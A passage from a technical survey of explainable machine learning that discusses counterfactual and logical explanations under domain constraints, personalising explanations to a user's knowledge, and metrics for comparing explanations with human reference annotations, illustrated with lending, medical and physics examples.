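which is 3 for a change from 34 to 31, and zero for any increase. For a feature with known causes, they penalise its distance from the value those causes predict. For example, the method compares a new rent with the rent that the new income would predict, and ignores the old rent. A penalty only discourages violations, so the search can still accept one if it gains enough elsewhere.

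To test this, they altered census records to make high incomes more common among younger people. A rival method that only kept its counterfactuals close to typical data always produced the desired class, but satisfied the constraints about 40% of the time. Their own methods did better. One of them, which learned from people's yes/no judgments of what was possible, satisfied the age constraint nearly 80% of the time after 100 judgments. The rival method's failure is understandable because census records cover people of different ages but don't follow anyone over time, so even more of them wouldn't show that people only get older.

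*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) objects to tying a changed feature to its causes. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, working out what would follow from a different rent means setting the rent, cutting its link to income, and leaving every other link in place. Mahajan and colleagues had defended their choice because people can rarely set a feature to any value regardless of its causes. An applicant who wants advice needs to know both the consequences of a change, which Pearl's method works out, and whether they could make that change, which the penalty addresses.

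### Logical explanations under constraints

A sufficient reason is a rule that guarantees the classifier's decision and would stop guaranteeing it if any one condition were dropped. The guarantee has to hold for every input, including impossible ones, so the reason may contain conditions that are needed only to exclude people who could not exist.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of a company that uses a classifier to shortlist graduates by the courses they took. The classifier accepts a graduate who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. If we ignore constraints on which courses can be taken together, the sufficient reason for this decision includes all three facts. But the university requires probability for the artificial intelligence course, so "artificial intelligence but not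 logic" is enough.

This works because Gorji and Rubin ignore impossible inputs, so these inputs can't count against a reason. In logical notation, they look for reasons for "constraint → decision". Treating impossible inputs as rejections would instead give "constraint ∧ decision", and every reason would then have to rule them out explicitly. In a case study of head-injury patients, one reason had three conditions under the first approach, but under the second it also listed the categories the patient did not belong to.

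Shorter reasons can mislead, however. Suppose a classifier refuses everyone without a credit history and ignores all other features, and nobody under 18 has a credit history. Then "the applicant is under 18" is a sufficient reason for refusal. It guarantees refusal and passes every test of basic coherence, but it is unfaithful because the classifier never uses age. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) call such reasons superfluous and show that their number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

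Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to discard a reason if another one covers all the same people and more. "No credit history" covers everyone under 18 and some adults as well, so it replaces the reason about age. The remedy can fail when two features always determine each other, such as age and year of birth on a fixed date. Reasons based on either feature then cover the same people, and the method may keep the one based on the feature that the classifier doesn't use.

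The comparison also takes a lot of computation. Without constraints, a program checks that some conditions guarantee a decision by showing that no input is a counterexample. With constraints, it must also show that every broader reason fails, which is a harder class of problem. Cooper and Amgoud therefore offer a version that checks only a sample of inputs, but its guarantees may fail outside the sample.

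Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how constraints change the length of explanations. They compared sufficient reasons, which answer "why?", with the smallest sets of features that would have to change for a different result, which answer "why not?". These are the average numbers of features for one of their lending datasets:

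| Classifier | "Why?" without rules | "Why?" with rules | "Why not?" without rules | "Why not?" with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Binarised neural network | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

Yu and colleagues prove that "why not?" explanations cannot get shorter in this way. In their example, a classifier predicts a low income for a separated man, and changing his marital status to "married" would reverse the prediction. But he is also listed as "not in family", and under the rules such a man cannot be married. The explanation therefore has to change both fields, whereas without the rules it changed only his marital status.

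### Faults in the explanation and faults in the classifier

When an explanation breaks a constraint, one has to check whether the input it describes could exist and, if so, whether the classifier's output for that input matches the explanation. Most classifiers return an answer for any input, however absurd. A lender's software may well approve the same applicant if they were three years younger, but advice to become younger is still faulty.

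An explanation that breaks a regularity can instead reveal a fault in the classifier. FICO requires that a more recent missed payment never improve the decision. Russell imagines an explanation in which the applicant would have succeeded if the last missed payment had been 7 months ago rather than 15. Such an applicant could easily exist, so if the classifier would accept them, it is at fault. Russell regards the explanation as grounds for contesting the decision, though his own classifier met FICO's requirements.

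Ustun and colleagues' results appear to include a real case. One change their method lists for a 28-year-old is to increase the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1. The solver considers only changes in the direction that the classifier's weights favour, so such a late payment must improve the applicant's score. Deleting the line because it is absurd would give the applicant more sensible advice, but it would also hide the defect from the lender. The same would be true of the well-known pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

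Counterfactuals that require impossible changes can still be useful. Russell trained a classifier on the law school records to predict first-year grades from race, an entrance test and earlier grades. It rated one student above average, and a counterfactual showed that it would have rated the student below average if the student had been black. This is direct evidence of racial bias in the classifier, though it is worthless as advice, and Ustun and colleagues' method would exclude it if race were on the list of fixed features. A lender could therefore run the search twice, once with only achievable changes to advise the applicant, and once with any valid input for the auditor.

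Feature attributions don't propose a new input, so the fault is harder to locate. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, starts with models known to be monotonic, so any violation in the scores must come from the attribution method. Shapley values computed against a fixed reference input gave good explanations when the model was monotonic in individual features. Some models must also respect an order between features, such as counting a payment 90 days late more heavily than one 30 days late. Integrated gradients gave reasonable explanations for these models, but only on average. This method adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from the reference input to the actual one.

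### Physical laws in scientific models

In the sciences, a natural law is often better established than the model. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) studied classifiers that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The classifiers used four features (groundwater depth, distance to an open face such as a river bank, slope, and strength of shaking) from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. One of Kumar's four requirements was that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.

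Earlier researchers found negative SHAP scores for shaking in some regions and concluded that their classifier broke the rule that stronger shaking should not lower the predicted risk. The scores do not establish this, because weakly shaken sites get negative scores even in a sound classifier, just as high incomes do in a model of credit risk. Kumar instead had a solver search for two sites that differ only in shaking, with the more strongly shaken site given the lower risk. The solver either returns such a pair or proves that none exists in the permitted range.

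The most accurate of the classifiers he highlights, at 82.5%, violated all four requirements. A version with monotonicity constraints met the requirement about shaking but still violated those that combine several features, and its accuracy fell to 69.3%. None of 33 variants both met every requirement and exceeded 80% accuracy. SHAP scores would not have reliably revealed the violations, because in some of the solver's counterexamples the feature responsible had the lowest score of the four features.

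Thirteen percentage points is a large loss from making a classifier obey a law of nature. Kumar attributes the violations to sparse and biased data. Another possible reason is that the rule about shaking holds only when everything else is equal, including the soil, and these classifiers have no soil measurements. If the more strongly shaken sites happened to have firmer ground, an accurate classifier would learn that stronger shaking sometimes goes with less risk, which would be true of the records and consistent with physics.

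Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, score a model's agreement with a law. Their model is not a classifier: it predicts a radar's readings from recordings of a person in motion. By the Doppler law, the frequency shift is f = 2v/λ, where v is the speed towards or away from the radar and λ is its wavelength. They multiply this speed by a factor α, leave sideways motion alone, and measure the factor m(α) by which the predicted frequency changes. The law requires m(α) = α, so the score is

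M = 1 − Σ(m(α) − α)² / Σ(α − ᾱ)²,

where ᾱ is the average of the factors tested. A perfect model scores 1. Over the range they use, one that responds 10% too weakly to a change in speed would score about 0.97, and one that does not respond at all about −2.2. They limit α to between −1.16 and 1.16 because the radar cannot resolve speeds above 2.6 metres per second.

They also looked for the parts of the network responsible for this agreement and found that half of its components recovered 91% of the score. This result explains how the network follows the law but not why it makes errors, because the search keeps components only for their contribution to following the law.

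### Rules that look like laws

Kumar says the thresholds in his requirements are engineering limits for one site, and other sites would need their own. Many constraints that programs apply as absolute also hold only in some settings. Cooper and Amgoud, like Gorji and Rubin, use "only women can be pregnant" as an example of a hard constraint. But a transgender man can be pregnant, and a hospital that records him as male will have an entry that this constraint rules out.

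In another example from Cooper and Amgoud, a method explains that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Each explanation may hold for every animal in a sample, but the platypus does both, so together they imply that it is and is not a mammal. Cooper and Amgoud's methods rule out such pairs only if they check all possible inputs rather than a sample.

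Rules extracted from data carry the same risk on a larger scale. Yu and colleagues' program found about 2,000 rules per dataset, such as "if married and male, then husband". The rules were about 99% accurate on new records. If those averages held within a single dataset, a typical new record would still break nearly 20 rules.

People who don't fit one of the program's rules can get worthless explanations. A married man who lives with his parents may appear on a form as somebody's child. If the rules exclude such men, no permitted input matches "married, male, not a husband", so it is trivially true that every permitted match is refused, and equally true that every one is approved. Yu and colleagues' proofs avoid this by assuming that the person whose decision is being explained fits the rules, so a program should check that first. Their method can also list the rules behind an explanation,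 which lets the reader reject an explanation that relies on a bad rule.

Even the rule that a higher income never raises the risk can fail in an accurate classifier. The rule holds all other features constant, and in the credit data one of them is the loan grade, which probably reflects income already. If two applicants both have grade D and one earns far more, something else must have lowered the richer applicant's grade, and it may make that person the worse risk. A lender might still require this monotonicity because customers and regulators expect it, but that is a policy rather than a law. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) sets out to measure how much the policy reduces predictive performance on five public credit datasets, and also examines the effect of imposing a constraint in the wrong direction.

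Established physical laws have limits too. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) imagines a program that derives a formula for gravitational energy from data:

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³.

Newton would have recognised the first term and objected to the second. He could have blamed the second on the program's bias toward certain formulas, distrusted the model, or concluded that his own theory was incomplete. A basic coherence check that required agreement with Newton's law would have removed the second term, even though general relativity predicts a term of this form for orbiting bodies.

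## Subjective plausibility: agreement with one person's beliefs

Unlike basic coherence, subjective plausibility depends on the reader. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a loan grade of D raised the predicted risk. A loan officer would find this obvious, while a first-time borrower who has never heard of loan grades might not know how to judge it. To predict either reaction, a program needs a user model, a record of what a particular person knows and believes. A system can build this record in conversation with the user or receive it in advance. On Sokol and Flach's checklist, novelty and personalisation depend on the user model as much as coherence does.

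### What a user model can record

For the applicant who earns $92,000 and asked to borrow the same amount, the record could take several forms (the entries are invented):

| Form | Entry | An explanation that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Known features | Loan amount, income, purpose, age | "Your loan grade raised your risk" |
| Directions of effect | A venture purpose raises the risk | "Your venture purpose lowered your risk" |
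| Rules | Anyone who earns over $80,000 repays | "Renters who borrow over 80% of their income default" |
| Causal graph | Income affects the loan grade | "With twice the income and the same grade, you would have got the loan" |
| Probabilities | Renters are 80% likely to be the worse risk | "Renting lowered your risk" |

A list of the features a person knows is the easiest to collect, but it measures familiarity more than plausibility because it leaves out what the person believes about each feature. The explanation "your venture purpose lowered your risk" passes because loan purpose is on this applicant's list, even though the applicant believes that a venture purpose raises risk. Loan grade is not on the list, so "your loan grade raised your risk" fails without contradicting any of the applicant's beliefs.

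A record of expected directions would reveal the conflict over the purpose. But it treats each feature separately, so unlike a rule, it can't express the belief that income matters only for large loans. A causal graph also shows which features change together. Probabilities also record how firmly the person holds each belief, but they require many more numbers. *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* instead uses weights on a knowledge graph (a network of concepts and the relations between them) to adapt rules to users with different expertise.

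To get this information from the user, Jeyasothy (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Génération d'explications post-hoc personnalisées*, suggests showing people the classifier's features and asking which ones make sense to them. She notes that people might pick the features they understand, the ones they can change, or the ones they think affect the outcome. The applicant understands age, can't change it, and may doubt that it matters, so whether they pick it depends on how they interpret the question. To collect rules, she suggests showing people cases one at a time and asking them to classify each one and give their reasons. The interviewer then has to check that nobody puts the same case in two classes.

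Beliefs also change during a conversation. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes a user model made of explicit hypotheses about a person's beliefs and knowledge, which the system revises as evidence comes in. The system keeps rival hypotheses open, such as when the applicant skips the line about loan grades and may either already know about them or not have understood the term.

### A surcharge on unfamiliar features

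Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, made the user model part of the search for an explanation. They choose the explanation e that minimises

agg(penaltyₓ(e), incompatibilityₓ(e, E)),

where x is the input, such as the loan application, and E is the user's knowledge. The penalty measures how poor e is as an explanation, regardless of the user. For a counterfactual, it is usually the distance from x. The incompatibility measures how badly e fits E, and agg combines the two numbers, for example in a weighted sum. Ustun and colleagues' ban on impossible changes fits the same formula, with an incompatibility of zero for permitted changes and an arbitrarily large one for the rest.

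Their own method, Knowledge Integration in Counterfactual Explanation (KICE), represents the user by a list of known features. Its cost is

cost(e) = ‖x − e‖² + λ Σ (xᵢ − eᵢ)²,

where the first term is the squared distance over all features and the sum covers only the features the user does not know. The parameter λ sets the surcharge on those features. KICE generates random inputs inside an ellipse around x that is narrower along the unknown features, and enlarges the ellipse until the classifier puts one of the inputs in a different class.

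Jeyasothy and colleagues give the example of a patient at risk of diabetes. Advice to lower blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and increase carbohydrate by 50 g may mean little to this patient, who would understand advice to run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg. The choice between such options depends on λ. Suppose that either lowering blood sugar by 1 unit or raising exercise by 1.5 units would change the prediction, and that the patient knows about exercise but not blood sugar. The change in blood sugar has a penalty of 1 + λ, while the change in exercise has a penalty of 1.5² = 2.25 regardless of λ. KICE therefore recommends lower blood sugar when λ is below 1.25 and more exercise when it is above.

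This assumes that the patient must do one or the other. If a bit of each also worked, so that the boundary between the two classes were a straight line, KICE would mix them and the mixture would shift gradually:

| λ | Change in blood sugar | Change in exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 1.14 |

Jeyasothy found both patterns when she tried eleven values of λ between 0 and 3 on two cases. In one, the counterfactual moved step by step. In the other, it hardly changed up to 1.2 and was completely different from 1.5 onwards, because the boundary there curved in a way that made mixtures score poorly. Users can't be expected to choose a sensible λ when its effect depends on the shape of a boundary they have never seen. Among other things, she suggests offering them several explanations made with different values.

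### What the experiments measured

Jeyasothy and colleagues tested KICE on an artificial set of points in two crescents, on Boston house prices (with "expensive" meaning above $21,000), and on breast cancer records. They had no real users. Instead, they trained a small decision tree on each dataset and counted the features it used as known. The table gives the average squared distance of each counterfactual from the original input, with the part along unknown features in brackets:

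| Dataset | Nearest counterfactual | KICE | Known features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.32 (0.14) | 0.42 (0.08) | 1.48 (0) |
| Boston | 1.48 (0.70) | 1.72 (0.13) | 2.26 (0) |
| Breast cancer | 8.82 (7.27) | 10.74 (1.25) | 22.42 (0) |

On the breast cancer records, KICE reduced the change in unknown features by 83% and increased the total change by only 22%. That is a good trade-off, but Jeyasothy and colleagues chose λ to get interesting results. They give its values as 4, 1 and 6, although the figures they report for Boston fit a value of about 3. The averages also leave out the cases where no change to known features alone would alter the class, which were 20% of the half-moons cases and 11% of the breast cancer cases. KICE is most useful in those cases, since it can still return an explanation. The experiments show that KICE makes the trade-off its formula describes, but they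 involved no real users, so they don't show whether anybody understands the results better.

If the classifier uses only features the user doesn't know, no value of λ will produce a familiar explanation. Jeyasothy sees two options: teach the user about the features first, or choose between the model and the user's knowledge. Choosing the user's knowledge would mean giving up on explaining the classifier.

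### Where personalisation costs faithfulness

KICE considers only inputs that the classifier puts in a different class, so the change it recommends would alter the prediction however large λ is. Personalisation makes the counterfactual longer without making it false, but it can make a feature attribution false.

Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration*, extended the approach to attributions with a method called KISM. Like LIME, it fits a linear formula e to the outputs f(z) on altered inputs z, but it minimises

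Σ (f(z) − e(z))² + Σ wᵢ² + λ Σ wᵢ².

The first sum is the formula's error, and the second keeps all its coefficients w small. The last sum covers only the features the user does not know and lowers their coefficients further.

Jeyasothy justifies this by arguing that features often occur together. Carrots are orange because they contain a lot of provitamin A, so if a classifier recognises a carrot, an explanation can cite either feature. She treats the two explanations as equivalent and prefers the colour for someone who has never heard of provitamin A. But they are equivalent only while the features occur together. If the classifier uses only provitamin A, painting a parsnip orange will not affect its output, though the colour explanation implies that it will. Body mass index was wrongly credited in the same way in Chen and colleagues' mortality model.

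The loss can be large. On the breast cancer records, KISM raised the one feature Jeyasothy had designated as known from an average rank of 13.2 to 8.5, but the penalty, which combines the formula's error with its complexity, rose from 9.45 to 26.32. She warns that personalisation can be used to manipulate users, because an explanation that draws only on what they already know may win their trust without representing the model. She advises measuring agreement with the user and agreement with the model separately, which a single combined objective does not do.

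### Agreement or novelty

Two people with the same knowledge may still want different explanations. In another version of the carrot example, a layperson and a food expert both say they know about colour and taste. The layperson wants an explanation in familiar terms, and the expert wants to learn something. Jeyasothy therefore defines incompatibility in two opposite ways, as the number of unknown features in the explanation or as the number of known ones.

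| Explanation | Incompatibility for the layperson | Incompatibility for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| "It is orange and tastes sweet" | 0 | 2 |
| "It is rich in provitamin A and sucrose" | 2 | 0 |

A system that has a perfect record of someone's knowledge must therefore also know what they want the explanation for.

Sokol and Flach ask for explanations that are both novel and coherent with prior beliefs, and accept that these aims have to be balanced. By novelty they mean something surprising, such as a rare feature value. The two aims conflict less than the table suggests, because an explanation can be new without contradicting anything the person believes. For example, a borrower who learns that lenders assign loan grades gains a belief without giving one up, but one who learns that the venture purpose lowered the risk has to abandon a belief. A record of the direction in which the borrower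 expected each feature to affect the risk can distinguish these cases, but a count of features can't.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) puts more weight on novelty. It proposes that when an AI system surprises its user, the explanation should omit the obvious and present whatever the user's beliefs and the conversation so far support least. This fits the results of *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study in which each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.3. Surprise accounted for only part of the variation in demand for explanations, so people probably have other reasons for wanting them.

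Explaining only surprising predictions, however, can leave users with a false belief about why the classifier made the others. Jeyasothy also developed a version of KICE for users whose knowledge consists of rules. It personalises the explanation only if the user's rule and the classifier give different classes. If they agree, she assumes that the user takes the rule as the explanation. Suppose the applicant's rule is that venture loans default, and the classifier also predicts default. The applicant would see no reason to ask for an explanation, and would go on believing that the loan's purpose had counted against them when it had counted in their favour.

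### Can an explanation that repeats beliefs explain anything?

Most applicants learn nothing about lending from the explanation "The loan was too large", but they can learn which of several familiar reasons was decisive for the classifier. They learn this only if the explanation would have been different had the classifier relied on something else, such as age. If the system chose the explanation because applicants readily accept it, they would have read the same words whatever the classifier did. KISM approaches this case as λ grows, because features the user does not know then disappear from the explanation even if the classifier depends on them.

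Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue for explanations that answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?". They base this partly on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. If a system recommends a different dose of a drug, SHAP scores for age and kidney function don't show a clinician why the new dose is medically reasonable. A good pharmacology textbook might explain why, but the explanation would be the same if the system had picked the dose for a bad reason. Meske and colleagues present their approach as a complement to methods such as SHAP, and they raise the question of how to keep such explanations faithful. I think using both is essential here, because their approach justifies the recommendation, and a justification can be sound even if the system reached the dose by accident.

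Prior beliefs have a legitimate role in interpreting a faithful explanation. Chen (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, uses causal diagrams to argue that, without assumptions about people's intuitions, explanations can improve people's understanding of how a model decides but not of where it errs. For example, a heatmap can show a radiologist that the classifier relied on a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, but the radiologist must already know that such markers are not signs of pneumonia to recognise this as a mistake.

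### Comparison with the explanation one would have given

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a theory of how people use their beliefs to read a heatmap. At first, people expect the classifier to decide as they would. When they see the heatmap, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible class, and they shift towards the class where the match is closer. Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule:

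P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

P(c | x) is the probability a person assigns, before seeing the heatmap e, to the classifier putting image x in class c. The sum covers all the classes under consideration. The remaining factor, p(e | c, x), is the probability that the person would have given this heatmap to explain class c:

p(e | c, x) = k exp(−k(1 − s))

Here s is the similarity between the heatmap and the person's own, where 1 is a perfect match, and k determines how fast the probability falls as s decreases.

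Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the classifier labelled an image "toaster" and a 30% chance that it chose "quill". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.2 to the one they would have drawn for a toaster and 0.7 to the one they would have drawn for a quill, and k is 5. These numbers are invented. The heatmap is then about 12 times as probable under "quill" as under "toaster", so their belief in "quill" rises from 30% to 84%.

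To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 images and asked which of two labels the classifier had chosen. One group of 46 saw a heatmap with each image, and a control group of 41 did not. Other participants marked the regions they thought important for each label, and Yang and colleagues used the averages of their drawings to approximate the heatmaps people would have given.

The control group chose the correct label 73% of the time, although the classifier had been right on only 30 of the 89 images. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that people project their own judgments onto the classifier. It could also mean that people expect image classifiers to be accurate. The images were easy for humans, so either explanation would lead people to choose the correct label.

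Heatmaps made people's guesses about the classifier's label 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong, but about 3 points less accurate when it was right. They made guesses worse on 33 of the 89 images, which the theory can explain. A classifier may reach the right label using an odd region of the image. The heatmap then looks unlike anything a person would have drawn for that label, so people infer that the classifier made a mistake.

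The theory's predictions for individual images had a correlation of 0.86 with how accurately people guessed. This somewhat overstates the theory's success, because its predictions start from the control group's answers to the same images. In a more demanding comparison with those answers alone, the full theory reduced the squared error by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The drawings are weaker evidence. For the wrong label, participants had to enclose the regions they believed "the robot attended to", but for the correct label they only had to enclose the object. Half of the drawings may therefore show where the object was rather than how anyone would have explained the label.

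KISM moves attribution scores towards features the user already considers important, which makes them more like the scores the user would have given. If the theory is right, this personalisation should also make users more confident that the classifier decided as they would have, including when it did not.

### Coherent beliefs about the system

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, use "coherent" to describe a person's beliefs about the AI system, not about the domain. They consider an explanation successful if it leaves the person with a mental model of the system's behaviour that further observations do not contradict.

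For example, suppose a bank tells the applicant that it refused the loan because it exceeded 80% of their income. The applicant now expects the bank to refuse anyone who asks for 90%. Then a friend who owns a house asks for 90% and gets it. The applicant concludes that the limit applies only to renters, and keeps this new model until another case contradicts it. Dix and colleagues would want the bank's system to avoid or resolve such a conflict. Jacovi and colleagues regard the revision as part of explaining, so they think explanation works best as a dialogue. The process is the same whether or not the applicant thinks renters are a bad risk.

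Jacovi and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera caused the software to read a 20 km/h sign as 50, the car drove at 50, and a bump threw it off course. According to the psychological research they draw on, people understand such an event by separating what the car took to be true (a limit of 50), why it did (the sign and the debris), and causes unrelated to its view of the world (the bump). When an explanation omits one of these components, people fill the gap themselves, often by imagining what they would have done in the car's place. Someone who hears only that the car was speeding may decide that it disregards speed limits, and will then be surprised when it slows down at the next clean sign. Jacovi and colleagues examined many kinds of explanation methods and found that every one omits at least one component.

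Their definition leaves out faithfulness, which they regard as useful for achieving coherence but not necessary, partly because a completely faithful explanation that people can read is probably unattainable. But anyone can look for contradictions, and if a sufficient search finds none, the explanation is correct enough.

This standard is harder to meet the more decisions a person sees. An applicant who sees only their own refusal will find almost any explanation coherent, even the generated text that attributed the refusal to their $92,000 income. An auditor with all 6,517 test applications could refute that explanation by comparing applicants with different incomes. But even the auditor can only establish that a mental model predicts the classifier's decisions. If a loan grade fully reflected past defaults, a classifier that used the grade and one that used the defaults could make identical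 decisions, and someone who believed the wrong one was in use would never see a decision that contradicted their belief.

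## Scoring coherence against a reference explanation

Most developers collect an expected explanation in advance instead of finding out what each user believes. A program then calculates how closely each generated explanation matches this reference explanation, so nobody has to judge the explanations one by one. The reference may be the region of an X-ray that a radiologist outlined, or the words in a film review that an annotator picked out.

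### Regions of an image

To compare a heatmap with an outlined region, the evaluator picks a threshold and counts every pixel above it as highlighted. Intersection over union (IoU) is then

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region.

Suppose a heatmap highlights 40 pixels, the radiologist marked 50, and 30 are in both. Together the regions cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, so the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. The result depends on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the heatmap might highlight 120 pixels, including all 50 the radiologist marked, and the IoU would fall to 50/120, or about 0.42.

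The pointing game needs no threshold. The evaluator takes the heatmap's highest-valued pixel and counts a hit if it lies inside the marked region. The hit rate is the share of images with a hit. A heatmap that spreads across the whole image still gets a hit if its peak is in the right place. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which presents a chest X-ray classifier with built-in explanations, therefore reports IoU as well. Its average IoU includes the classifier's false alarms. A false alarm has no marked region to overlap, so it scores zero even if the heatmap describes the classifier perfectly.

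*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) adapts the pointing game to language models that accept images. Each model named one cell of a grid laid over the X-ray, and the answer counted as a hit if at least half of that cell lay inside the marked region. In the 4.4% of images where no cell met this condition, any overlap counted. A hit under these rules is therefore not quite equivalent to placing a single point correctly.

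A method that always pointed at the centre of the image would often hit large central regions, such as an enlarged heart, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that comparisons with human annotations are vulnerable to such trivial strategies. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used radiologists' eye movements as the reference, with a correlation score that corrects for the general tendency to look at the centre. The radiologists' agreement with each other on this score was 0.028, which means that each radiologist's gaze was only slightly closer to the average of the others than to that general tendency.

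### Words and rankings

For text, evaluators usually compare sets of words. Take an invented film review: "A slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me." An annotator who thinks it positive marks five words: "acting", "superb", "ending", "moved" and "me". The four words with the highest attribution scores are "superb", "slow", "acting" and "moved", so three are shared. Precision is the share of chosen words that the annotator marked, 3/4, and recall is the share of marked words that the explanation chose, 3/5. Token F1 combines them:

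F1 = 2 × shared / (chosen + marked) = 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) = 0.67.

The IoU of the same two sets is 3/6, or 0.5. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an F1 of 0.67 in one paper is no better than an IoU of 0.5 in another.

Someone also has to decide how many words the explanation chooses. If the next two words in the ranking are "start" and "ending", taking six words instead of four raises the F1 to 0.73, while taking three lowers it to 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this decision by using the whole ranking. A common way to calculate it is

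AUPRC = (1/m) Σ k/rₖ,

where m is the number of marked words and rₖ is the rank of the k-th marked word in the explanation's order. If the marked words come 1st, 3rd, 4th, 6th and 8th, the score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/6 + 5/8) / 5 = 0.74. That sounds high, but a random order of this review's 13 words would average about 0.50.

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, scored eight attribution methods on 2,000 film reviews in which annotators had marked the phrases that justified the verdict. They used token F1, AUPRC and IOU-F1, which counts two passages as a match when their IoU is above 0.5 and calculates F1 from the matches.

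| Method | IOU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.206 | 0.316 | 0.290 |
| The seven others | 0.185 to 0.188 | 0.293 to 0.297 | 0.245 to 0.256 |

SHAP matches the annotators best, and the other methods score almost the same as each other. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen words as a baseline, so it is hard to know whether any of these scores is good. On the four measures of faithfulness in the same test, SHAP came fourth once, second to last twice and last once, so a developer who chose a method by its match with the annotators would have chosen one of the less faithful methods.

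When the explanation is a set of scores for an applicant's details, the reference can be a ranking of how much each detail ought to matter. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The table applies it to four of the scores for the $92,000 venture loan, with a loan officer's invented expectations. The first pair of ranks concerns only the size of the influence, and the second pair runs from the feature that raises the risk most to the one that lowers it most.

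| Feature | Score | Rank by size | Expected | Rank by direction | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Venture purpose | −0.0720 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Income | −0.0569 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Age | −0.0092 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The correlation is 0.8 by size and 0.4 by direction. Ranking by size hides the main conflict, which is that the officer expects a venture purpose to raise the risk, but according to the score it lowered the risk. Nauta and colleagues also report criticisms of the correlation measures, for instance that Kendall's tau, an alternative to Spearman's, can mislead at the tail end of a ranking.

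### Justifiability of a rule model

For rule-based classifiers, the reference can be a list of the directions in which each variable is expected to affect the outcome. Martens and colleagues proposed such a measure in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (2011). They called it justifiability, the extent to which a model agrees with existing domain knowledge. They check a rule model by laying out its rules as a decision table and looking for places where the outcome changes in the opposite direction to the one expected.

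Suppose an invented lender approves everyone who earns at least $30,000, except renters who earn more than $80,000:

| | Under $30,000 | $30,000 to $80,000 | Over $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Owns | refuse | approve | approve |

The expectation is that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Each row has two steps from one income band to the next, and one of the four steps breaks this expectation, so a simple score for income is 3/4. If the expectation for housing is that owning never hurts, all three comparisons between the rows agree with it, and housing scores 1. An evaluator who cares more about income than housing can give income more weight in the average.

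A low score for a rule model can only come from a problem with the classifier, because the rules are the classifier, whereas a low score for a heatmap can have other causes. The score of 0.75 means that this lender actually refuses some renters for earning too much.

### Proxies for a plausible counterfactual

Counterfactuals seldom come with a reference, since people rarely write down in advance which change they would expect. Developers instead measure other properties that they assume indicate plausibility. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods and found four main assumptions: that a plausible counterfactual is close to the original input, changes the right features, resembles the training data, or comes from a real record in that data.

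Closeness is the most common proxy. One version adds up the changes to all the features:

L₁ = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

Keane and colleagues object that a counterfactual can be close to the original and still make no sense. For a house with two rooms, a counterfactual with 2.312 rooms is closer (a distance of 0.312) than one with three rooms (a distance of 1), but only the second describes a house. In another of their examples, the original is a recording of brain activity. A real recording from the other class is at a distance of 38.29. An artificial one is much closer, at 3.88, but contains a spike that puts it outside the range of the data. They doubt that users would find either plausible. If they are right, the real recording is also a counterexample to the assumption that a counterfactual is plausible if it resembles the data.

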